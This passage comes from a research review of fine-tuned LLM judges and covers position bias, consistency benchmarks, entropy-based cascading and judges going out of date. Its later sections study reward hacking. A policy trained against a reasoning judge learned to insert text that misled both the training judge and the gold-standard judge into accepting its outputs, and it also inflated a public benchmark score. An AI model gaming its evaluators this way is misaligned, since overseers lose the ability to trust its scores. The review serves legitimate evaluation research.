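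I think these results show that JudgeLM's validation set is a poor test of general judging ability, since a classifier as small as DeBERTa can score 81% on it. They don't show that a larger judge can do no better than DeBERTa, because Huang and colleagues tested only the smallest JudgeLM. The 33-billion-parameter version reached 89.0% on the validation set. Since the three models learned from the same labels, I would expect them to agree closely whether or not they had learned anything general.

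If a judge still followed instructions, a prompt that asked about factual errors or toxicity should work better than its usual prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this with Auto-J and Prometheus on three sets of invented facts and on ToxicChat. The specific prompt lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. F1 rose in three and fell in five, so the specific prompt gave no clear benefit.

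On SALAD-Bench, a set of safety comparisons, Auto-J scored 71.8% with its usual prompt and 86.9% with one about safety, so at least this judge could still respond to a new instruction. However, the researchers report only accuracy and F1, and two prompts can do equally well on both while producing many different individual verdicts. For the facts and toxicity tests, the researchers searched for the best cut-off between the two labels, which could hide a shift in the scores. The comparison did not include JudgeLM.

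The strongest support comes from prompts that asked the judges to explain before giving a verdict. JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first, as they were trained to do. This format bias is more basic than the trouble with reference answers, and reference drop wouldn't fix it, because both of JudgeLM's training formats put the scores first.

Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt hurt JudgeLM even more, lowering its accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. Worked examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, a drop less than half as large as JudgeLM's. Asking GPT-4 to reason first raised its accuracy only slightly, to 77.1%. These results, which Huang and colleagues report themselves, don't support the contrast they draw between JudgeLM and closed models, which they describe as improving by a large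 margin with both kinds of prompt.

Huang and colleagues don't compare JudgeLM with its base model, Vicuna. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna usually failed even to output two scores, so JudgeLM may have been weak at unfamiliar tasks because Vicuna was weak, not because of the fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure position bias separately. Their study is good evidence against replacing GPT-4 with a small judge of that generation, but it doesn't show whether order-swapped training carries over to new material.

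### Measuring both orders on unfamiliar questions

JudgeBench, the set of 350 hard pairs from the reinforcement-learning experiments, comes closer to testing this. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built it from exam, puzzle, maths and coding questions with known solutions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can tell little from style about which is right.

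The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets credit for two correct verdicts, or for one correct verdict and one tie, but none if it picks a different winner in each order. The score measures consistent accuracy with some allowance for ties, so it isn't enough on its own to tell how often a judge changes its verdict.

*J4R* did measure consistency on this benchmark. Reinforcement learning that linked the two orders made a judge more consistent, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's judgments made it less consistent. The effect on unfamiliar pairs therefore depends on the training method.

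*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has the most useful comparison of released judges with their base models. Its benchmark, Sage, has 650 questions taken from real chatbot conversations and an existing benchmark. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote six answers to each question, which makes 15 pairs. Every judge compared each pair in both orders and could call a tie. The table gives consistency, calculated as 100% minus the published rate of inconsistent pairs.

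| Base model | Consistency, base | Fine-tuned judge | Consistency, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | M-Prometheus-3B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | JudgeLRM-3B | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | M-Prometheus-7B | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | JudgeLRM-7B | 35.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.5% | Prometheus 2, 7B | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | Skywork-Critic-8B | 56.0% |

Five of the six judges were more consistent than their base models, by 13 to 29 points. These gains are larger than the one from swap augmentation in JudgeLM's ablation, and they appear on material outside the judges' own test sets. This is the best evidence that judge training reduces order sensitivity more generally, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one technique. Prometheus 2, for example, learned from pairs in which each position won equally often, but it also had much more training in judging than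 Mistral did.

The judges are still very inconsistent after training. When the answers are swapped, a judge that chose at random between the two would keep its verdict on half of the pairs, and one that chose at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would do so on a third. Three of the four base models kept their verdict on less than a third, which random guessing can't explain, so they must have had a strong position bias. Training seems to have removed much of that bias, but no judge was much more consistent than one guessing at random between two answers.

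That is partly because the pairs are so close. All six answers to a question come from one model, and 20 people who judged a sample of the questions needed over ten minutes per pair. Their consistency was 66.8%, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure also reflects ordinary disagreement between people. Close pairs still occur in practice, when a judge labels several answers from one policy.

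JudgeLRM-3B became less consistent after training. The researchers suspect that the small model learned biases from its training data, and that the larger version could reason well enough to avoid some of them. The larger version's consistency rose by about 31 points on maths and 34 on safety, but only by 7 to 10 points on factual questions, precise instructions and questions that test whether an answer stays on topic. An average over a mixed benchmark can therefore hide a kind of question on which training barely helped.

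Without special training, newer general-purpose models did better than any of these judges. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict on 61.2% of the hard pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 75.0%. A developer who wants a consistent small judge should probably start by choosing a better base model. Changing the prompt can also help, since the rate of inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1% when a general-purpose model first wrote a rubric for each question and used it for all 15 pairs.

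Sage doesn't measure how accurate the six trained judges are. Its makers argue that consistency can stand in for accuracy because, among 13 general-purpose models, the less consistent ones also made more mistakes on two other benchmarks. That relationship may not hold for judges trained to be consistent. In the *J1* experiment, a consistency reward made an 8-billion-parameter judge change its verdict much less often without making it more accurate on average. Anyone who selects judges by consistency alone could therefore favor judges that are more consistent but no more accurate.

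Results from *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) also show how much order sensitivity depends on the task. The benchmark compares pairs of speech recordings on five specific vocal qualities. One of the judges tested, SpeechJudge, was fine-tuned mainly to assess how natural speech sounds overall. It favoured the second recording on all five criteria, and its accuracy differed by 29.4 points depending on whether the right recording came first or second. That gap was the largest of any model tested, and SpeechJudge's consistency was the lowest. The researchers attribute its poor results to the difference between its training task and theirs. This fits the idea that a judge chooses by position when it can't apply the criterion, although a comparison with SpeechJudge's own base model would strengthen the case.

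General-purpose models have the same problem on some datasets. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a judge comparing long texts picked the same position in both orders. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 on 55.6% in another. A low flip rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, whether or not the judge is fine-tuned.

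### Training on more varied prompts

If judges fail on new prompts because they trained on only one, the obvious remedy is to train them on many. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a judge called RISE this way in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. GPT-4o randomly rewrote the judging instructions, sometimes adding detail to the criteria or replacing them. The output format also varied, and 60% of the prompts were in Chinese and 40% in English. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary chat, meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

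GPT-4o then judged each pair in both orders. If it chose the known better answer both times, its judgment went into supervised fine-tuning. The harder pairs went into a second stage. There, the partly trained judge wrote several judgments for each pair and was trained with DPO to prefer the right ones. Yu and colleagues also made the better answer the longer one in half of the pairs, so length couldn't predict the verdict.

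The 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on 40,000 samples in total, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the same family. Applying only the second training stage to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised its score from 87.0% to 91.8%, a slightly smaller gain but the cleanest comparison with a model not trained as a judge.

Most of RISE's lead came from reasoning pairs, where it scored 98.8% against 87.5% for the general-purpose model. RewardBench takes some of its maths material from the project that produced PRM800K, which was part of RISE's training data. Yu and colleagues checked that no items overlap, but the style of the answers was probably familiar. Familiarity may also have contributed to the gain on hard chat pairs, from 76.1% to 83.3%, because RewardBench includes pairs from LLMBar and RISE's training data include the *OffsetBias*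 pairs, some of which copy LLMBar's method.

RISE is evidence against one of Huang and colleagues' claims. It averaged 83.4 on seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning and chat, compared with 83.1 for the general-purpose model. So fine-tuning a judge doesn't have to destroy its other abilities, at least with a larger model and some ordinary chat in the training data.

The evidence on new prompts is thinner. Yu and colleagues tried RewardBench's standard English prompt, a short Chinese one and a detailed Chinese one, and accuracy hardly changed. But RISE had trained on prompts in both languages, and it did best with the detailed Chinese prompt, which resembles its training instructions. All three prompts ask for pairwise comparison, and the researchers list direct scoring among the tasks on which RISE isn't yet reliable. They also didn't train a version on a single prompt, so the stability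 could come from the larger base model instead of the rewriting.

The RISE paper describes filtering the training data by judging answers in both orders, but it doesn't report how often RISE changes its verdict after a swap. Varied prompts look like a sensible way to reduce format bias, but it is still untested whether they reduce position bias on new material.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

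Huang and colleagues propose a different solution, which accepts that a small judge will fail on some material. In their method, CascadedEval, the fine-tuned judge handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to GPT-4. They measure confidence with entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many:

SE = −(1/*T*) × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

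The inner sum covers every word *v* in the model's vocabulary at one output step. The outer sum adds the *T* steps, and dividing by *T* gives the average. Suppose the judge is about to write a score and gives 95% probability to 8 and 5% to 7. The entropy of that step is 0.20, compared with 0.69 if it gives 50% to each.

A second version subtracts the base model's entropy on the same output:

SE-Cali = SE(judge) − SE(base model)

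Subtracting the base model's entropy from the judge's is meant to detect whether a case resembles the training data. If the judge's entropy is 0.20 and the base model's is 0.70, the result is −0.50, and the judge's confidence must come from its fine-tuning. If both are 0.20, the result is zero. As written, both formulas give confident verdicts low values, but the paper treats high-scoring cases as the confident ones, so its experiments presumably reversed the sign.

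The table shows the results when the half of the cases judged with less confidence goes to GPT-4. The third column is the average of the two judges' accuracies, which is the expected result of sending a random half instead. All figures are percentages.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Less confident half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
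| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM | 68.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J | 45.3 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Average | 69.7 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

Accuracy rose by 7.8 points on average and came close to GPT-4's at about half the API cost. Using GPT-4 on a random half of the cases would be expected to add 4.6 of those points. Choosing the cases by confidence added the other 3.2, so the confidence measure is useful, but less so than the full gain suggests.

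Subtracting the base model's entropy seems unnecessary for JudgeLM. In the half of cases where each measure indicated higher confidence, JudgeLM was right 95.1% of the time on SALAD-Bench with plain entropy and 91.6% with the subtraction. On PandaLM's test, the subtraction did better, with 79.8% against 78.0% for plain entropy. Plain entropy also takes less compute because it doesn't require running a second model.

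A judge that strongly prefers the first answer, or the longer one, can give a wrong verdict with low entropy, and CascadedEval would keep that verdict. The published results don't include LLMBar, where this is most likely to happen, and they don't compare verdicts across the two answer orders.

For position bias, a developer could use a more direct signal by running the small judge on both answer orders and sending the stronger model only the pairs on which the verdict changes. With the smallest released JudgeLM judge, that would be about 16% of the pairs in JudgeLM's own validation set. With most of the fine-tuned judges, it would be about half or more of Sage's hard pairs, so the cost would rise as the material became harder for the judge. This method would still miss every pair on which the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders.

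## Does it hold for newer models, new questions and policies trained against the judge?

Even if the task and prompt format stay the same, a judge will have to score unfamiliar material over time. Developers release stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the judge's training data, and evaluators replace old questions. If the judge's scores are used as rewards to train a policy, the policy's answers also change in response to those scores.

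### Answers from stronger models

To measure how well judges assess newer models, Singh and colleagues had nine open models answer each question 20 times. The questions came from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. On DeepScaleR, four weak models were right in 17 to 26% of attempts and five strong models in 42 to 50%. The strong models include successors to some of the weak ones, such as Gemma 3 after Gemma 2, so they represent the future models a judge will have to assess.

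The researchers trained each judge on one set of answers, weak or strong, and tested it on both. The two sets used the same questions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The researchers trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both together, using explanations written by GPT-4o. They tested each judge on 2,500 pairs in both orders and scored it by consistent accuracy.

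Let *J*<sub>weak</sub> be a judge trained on weak models' answers and *A*<sub>strong</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>) its consistent accuracy on strong models' answers. The main measures are:

- Future-proofing = *A*<sub>strong</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>) − *A*<sub>weak</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>)
- Retraining gain = *A*<sub>strong</sub>(*J*<sub>strong</sub>) − *A*<sub>strong</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>)
- Backward compatibility = *A*<sub>weak</sub>(*J*<sub>strong</sub>) − *A*<sub>weak</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>)

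Future-proofing is how much an old judge's accuracy changes between old answers and new ones. Retraining gain is how much more accurate an up-to-date judge is than the old one on new answers. Backward compatibility is the same comparison on old answers.

The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on DeepScaleR, using weak models' answers, scored 68.56% on weak answers and 65.36% on strong ones, so its future-proofing is −3.20 points. Training on strong models' answers instead raised its score on strong answers to 69.73%, a retraining gain of 4.37 points. Its score on weak answers was then 66.30%, down from 68.56%, so its backward compatibility is −2.26 points.

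The table gives these measures for every judge on new DeepScaleR questions, in percentage points.

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Retraining gain | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | −3.03 | – | – |
| | Supervised | −4.15 | 0.30 | −1.94 |
| | DPO | −5.47 | 6.97 | 0.20 |
| | Both | −3.18 | 3.98 | −0.87 |
| Ministral-8B | None | −4.67 | – | – |
| | Supervised | −4.02 | 1.99 | −3.31 |
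| | DPO | −1.55 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| | Both | −3.46 | 7.60 | 2.10 |
| Mistral-24B | None | −2.72 | – | – |
| | Supervised | −0.92 | 1.13 | −1.64 |
| | DPO | −3.20 | 4.37 | −2.26 |
| | Both | −6.20 | 5.93 | −2.89 |

Singh and colleagues conclude from the negative future-proofing values that fine-tuned judges struggle with answers from newer models. But the average drop on strong answers was 3.6 points for the trained judges and already 3.5 points for the base models before any judge training, so strong models' mistakes may simply be harder to find.

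The retraining gain is better evidence that a judge goes out of date, because it compares two judges on the same pairs. It was positive in all nine cases, at about 4 to 8 points whenever the training included DPO and 2 points or less for supervised training. With 2,500 pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

Judges also became better suited to the kind of answer they trained on. In eight of nine cases, a judge trained on strong answers performed better on strong answers than on weak ones, whereas the untrained models performed better on weak ones. Some of this may come from familiarity with particular models, since the same models wrote the training and test answers. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well a retrained judge would handle answers from a newer model.

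A judge trained on out-of-date answers can still be much better than one with no judge training. On strong answers, the DPO-trained Mistral-24B judge that had seen only weak answers scored 65.4%, up from 38.0% before training. Training method mattered far more here than the age of the training answers, since a supervised judge trained on up-to-date answers reached only 47.7%.

Judging older models' answers was less of a problem. Replacing weak training answers with strong ones lowered judges' performance on weak answers by an average of 1.1 points and raised it on strong ones by 4.1. The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO got worse on older answers, although the paper's abstract claims that DPO-trained judges consistently improve on them. A developer who has to judge both old and new models can still mostly rely on answers from the new ones for training.

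All of these effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained judges from two of the base models. Future-proofing ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points, the retraining gain from 1.3 to 4.4, and backward compatibility from −0.2 to 1.4. The researchers suggest that newer answers cause less trouble on knowledge questions than on hard maths. The MMLU-Pro judges also trained on only 10,000 samples instead of 70,000, which may partly explain the smaller effects.

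We can't tell from these results whether a reduction in position bias lasts. Singh and colleagues report only consistent accuracy, and a judge that scores 65% on it could give the same verdict in both orders on anywhere from 65% to 100% of pairs. Judges tend to flip more on hard pairs, so we might expect more flips on strong models' answers, but confirming this would require the separate verdicts for each order.

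### Updating an old judge

A developer can continue training an old judge on newer answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges on DeepScaleR. Each judge had already been trained on the weak answers for three passes, and they trained it on the strong answers for one more. The table shows consistent accuracy on new questions, with weak answers first and strong answers second.

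| Answers used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Weak, then strong | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |
| Strong only | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

In the researchers' own results, judges trained from scratch scored higher on strong answers than judges given continued training, by 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-24B. These scores don't support their claim that the advantage of retraining from scratch approaches zero for both models. The researchers also describe continued training as a more balanced way to adapt, but for Ministral-8B it had no effect on strong answers and lowered accuracy on weak ones by about a point.

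The comparison is somewhat unfair to continued training, because the judges trained from scratch went through the strong answers three times. The result also depends on a DPO setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The table uses the stricter of the two values tested. With the looser one, accuracy on strong answers fell to 53.1% for Ministral-8B and 62.4% for Mistral-24B, below where both had started, although Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better. Until someone tests longer continued training, starting again from the base model looks like the safer choice.

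### New questions

To isolate the effect of new questions, Singh and colleagues made two test sets. One has new answers to questions from the training set, and the other has answers to questions outside it. The table shows consistent accuracy on DeepScaleR for Mistral-24B, trained and tested on strong models' answers.

| Training | Questions seen in training | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
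| None | 37.7 | 38.0 | +0.3 |
| Supervised | 50.1 | 47.7 | −2.4 |
| DPO | 79.1 | 69.7 | −9.4 |
| Both | 81.3 | 71.1 | −10.2 |

The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The trained judges must have learned something about the individual questions. Every training pair contained a right answer, so perhaps the judges remembered some of the solutions and could recognize them in answers they had never seen.

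Supervised judges usually lost the least accuracy on new questions. The researchers take this as a sign that they generalize best, but these judges had also gained less from training. Supervised fine-tuning improved Mistral-24B by 12.4 points on questions seen in training and by 9.7 on new ones, or 78% as much, compared with 77% for DPO and 76% for both methods together. The DPO judge was also 22 points more accurate than the supervised one on new questions, so its larger drop is no reason to avoid it.

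For all the DeepScaleR judges, between 60% and 100% of the improvement carried over to new questions. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to the questions it was trained on could therefore overestimate its accuracy by as much as 10 points. Because a judge can be more accurate on those questions, it makes sense to train it on the same questions as the policy if they are already known.

### A near-perfect score from an irrelevant cue

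Testing on new questions doesn't help if the test data contain the same accidental clue as the training data. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case among judges trained to read the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, and name the step where a run went wrong. In one run, an agent playing a text game had to put a cellphone in a desk but picked up a CD instead, reasoning that a CD is much the same kind of object.

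The benchmark, Who&When Pro, creates such errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. ALFAgent, the agent in this part of the benchmark, records its reasoning at each step, but the logs contain no reasoning after the step with the added instruction. The last step with any reasoning is therefore the one with the error in 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%), and a program can pick it out without analyzing what the text says.

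Xu and Gao fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on these logs, twice each, and tested the four resulting judges on logs from other tasks. All four scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without this fine-tuning, scored 58.8%.

The researchers then had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill each empty reasoning field after the error with a sentence giving a plausible purpose for the agent's next action. The error's position, the actions and the original reasoning stayed the same, but the reasoning now continued to the end of the log. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

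| Judge | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| The same 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, no fine-tuning | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no fine-tuning | 9.0 |

The small judges' accuracy fell to about 1 to 2%, below the 3% expected from picking one of the 30 steps at random. They had learned that reasoning stops at the error. Every answer that became wrong pointed to a step after the error, but the judges weren't simply picking the new last step, since no fine-tuned judge moved more than 8.4% of its answers there.

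Other checks support this explanation. Rewording the error step didn't hurt the fine-tuned judges, and neither did adding a filler sentence to every step before it, which leaves the end of the reasoning in place. But the result depends on which text is added. When the researchers instead filled the fields after the error with one generic sentence, the losses of the fine-tuned and other judges overlapped, so a developer who tried only that version might have missed the problem.

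The benchmark score did not reveal the problem because the test logs came from the same process as the training logs. A judge that only detected where the reasoning ended scored about 100%, as a judge that checked every step would have. Only one log did not fit the pattern, which is far too few to distinguish the two.

The larger judges did learn something else, since they were still right on about 64 to 69% of the altered logs, compared with 54.7% for GPT-4.1. But this could be another shortcut. The error steps are worded so distinctively that a simple word-counting classifier found the error in all 311 original logs. It looked at each step separately, so it couldn't have found the error by checking whether the CD was the wrong object for the task.

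These judges locate errors instead of comparing answers, and the cue comes from one agent in one benchmark. But the training process is the same, and the result is a reason to be cautious about validation sets built like the training data, such as JudgeLM's, where a tiny classifier nearly matched a much larger judge. Filling in the missing reasoning, like swapping two answers, tests whether the verdict stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. A developer could also train on the altered logs, as in swap augmentation, but Xu and Gao didn't test this.

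### Why policies move toward a judge's mistakes

A policy trained on a judge's scores learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy writes more of that kind. The judge then scores answers unlike those it was trained and tested on, and its errors affect a larger share of them.

To make this precise, write the judge's score for an answer *y* as *q*(*y*) + *e*(*y*), where *q* is the answer's real quality and *e* is the judge's error. Policy training often maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, *π*<sub>0</sub>. If *β* is the weight of this penalty, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

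*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*q*(*y*)/*β*) × exp(*e*(*y*)/*β*)

An extra point from the judge's error raises an answer's probability just as much as an extra point of quality does.

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers contain needless jargon, and the judge gives these answers one point too many. All the answers are otherwise equally good. With *β* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an answer with needless jargon by *e*², or about 7.4, so the share of such answers rises from 10% to 45%. With *β* = 0.25, it rises to 86%, and with no penalty, to 100%. A test on the starting policy's answers would find the error in only 10% of them.

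A stronger penalty slows this drift, but it also slows real improvement, because *β* divides quality and error alike.

If the order of the answers is random, position bias mostly adds noise to the rewards, because the policy can't influence which answer comes first. But if the judge prefers long or confidently worded answers, the policy can get higher rewards by writing that way. Training the judge on order-swapped pairs could therefore make the rewards less noisy while leaving the policy free to exploit the judge's other biases.

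### What happened to policies trained on fine-tuned judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this kind of drift under controlled conditions. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct. They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores.

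Some of these judges output only a score, while others reason first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the correct one.

The trained judges then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's average score, weighted by probability. For example, if a judge gave 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reward was 8.4. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

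Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the top score from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the gold-standard judge depended on the kind of judge used in training. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard judge's scores for the policies |
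|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar to the row above |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Similar to the score-only judges |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Similar to the score-only judges |

The policies trained against the score-only judges had learned to get high scores from the training judge in ways that didn't earn high scores from the gold-standard judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent the fall. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried four weights for the penalty on moving away from the starting policy, and none prevented the fall.

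Agreement on a fixed test set predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14-billion-parameter score-only judge agreed with the gold-standard judge more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it scored worse.

With reasoning judges, scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to raise its scores by adding text that misled the judge into accepting its outputs as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

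The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even though it was prompted to mark down manipulative answers. Several further changes to the prompt didn't help.

The same policy also misled a different judge on a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared its outputs with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used a similar strategy to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

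Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective if the goal is a high score from the gold-standard judge. They also conclude that deception can produce such a score, and they warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

The contrast between the two kinds of judge may come from which faults they share with the gold-standard judge. A reasoning judge that imitates the gold-standard judge's reasoning may also pick up its faults. A policy that exploits those faults would then get high scores from both judges. The score-only judges had different faults, so the gold-standard judge could detect when a policy exploited them. The results for reasoning judges without an imitation stage fit this explanation, because the gold-standard judge's scores for their policies also fell. The effect of reasoning length would fit too, since judges that imitated short reasoning,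 averaging 43 tokens, led to more exploitation that the gold-standard judge could detect than judges that imitated 200 tokens of reasoning.

If this is right, a teacher model can't be the only evaluator of policies trained with a judge that imitates it. Human raters or an unrelated model would also have to evaluate the policy's answers. The problem applies to any judge that learns from a teacher and is then evaluated against the same teacher, as JudgeLM is with GPT-4.

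Liu and colleagues suggest that future work update the judge's prompts and rubrics during development, train it on manipulative answers and combine several judges. Labels for such answers can't come from the gold-standard judge alone, because it accepts them. The shelf-life results suggest that brief extra training may not be enough to update an old judge.

### Debiased and ordinary judges as trainers

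None of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, Xu and Gao, or Liu and colleagues compares the answers of policies trained on debiased and ordinary versions of the same judge. They therefore don't show whether a debiased judge produces a less biased policy.

Liu and colleagues' test of rubrics comes closest. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge was trained with these rubrics and used them to score the policies. The rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge by 1.9 points, but the policies still learned to exploit the smaller judge. However, rubrics don't target a particular bias, and the researchers measured the policies' overall scores, not features such as answer length.

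A direct test could train two judges from the same base model on the same preference pairs. One judge would also train on extra pairs, with the longer answer worse in half of them and better in the other half. Each judge would then train a policy from the same starting point. If the debiasing works, the policy trained against the debiased judge should show a smaller increase in answer length, and human raters should find its answers at least as good as the other policy's. The raters are necessary because the policy could learn to produce another feature that the judge overrates.

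The computation required may be one reason such comparisons are rare. Training one policy with a reasoning judge took Liu and colleagues about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which were used to run the judge. A developer could get a first indication with much less computation by sampling, say, 64 answers per prompt from an unchanged policy and having each judge pick the best one. If the ordinary judge picks much longer answers than the debiased judge, with no difference in quality, a policy trained on the ordinary judge would probably become more long-winded too. This test wouldn't reveal exploits like the one Liu and colleagues found, which appeared only after hundreds of training steps.
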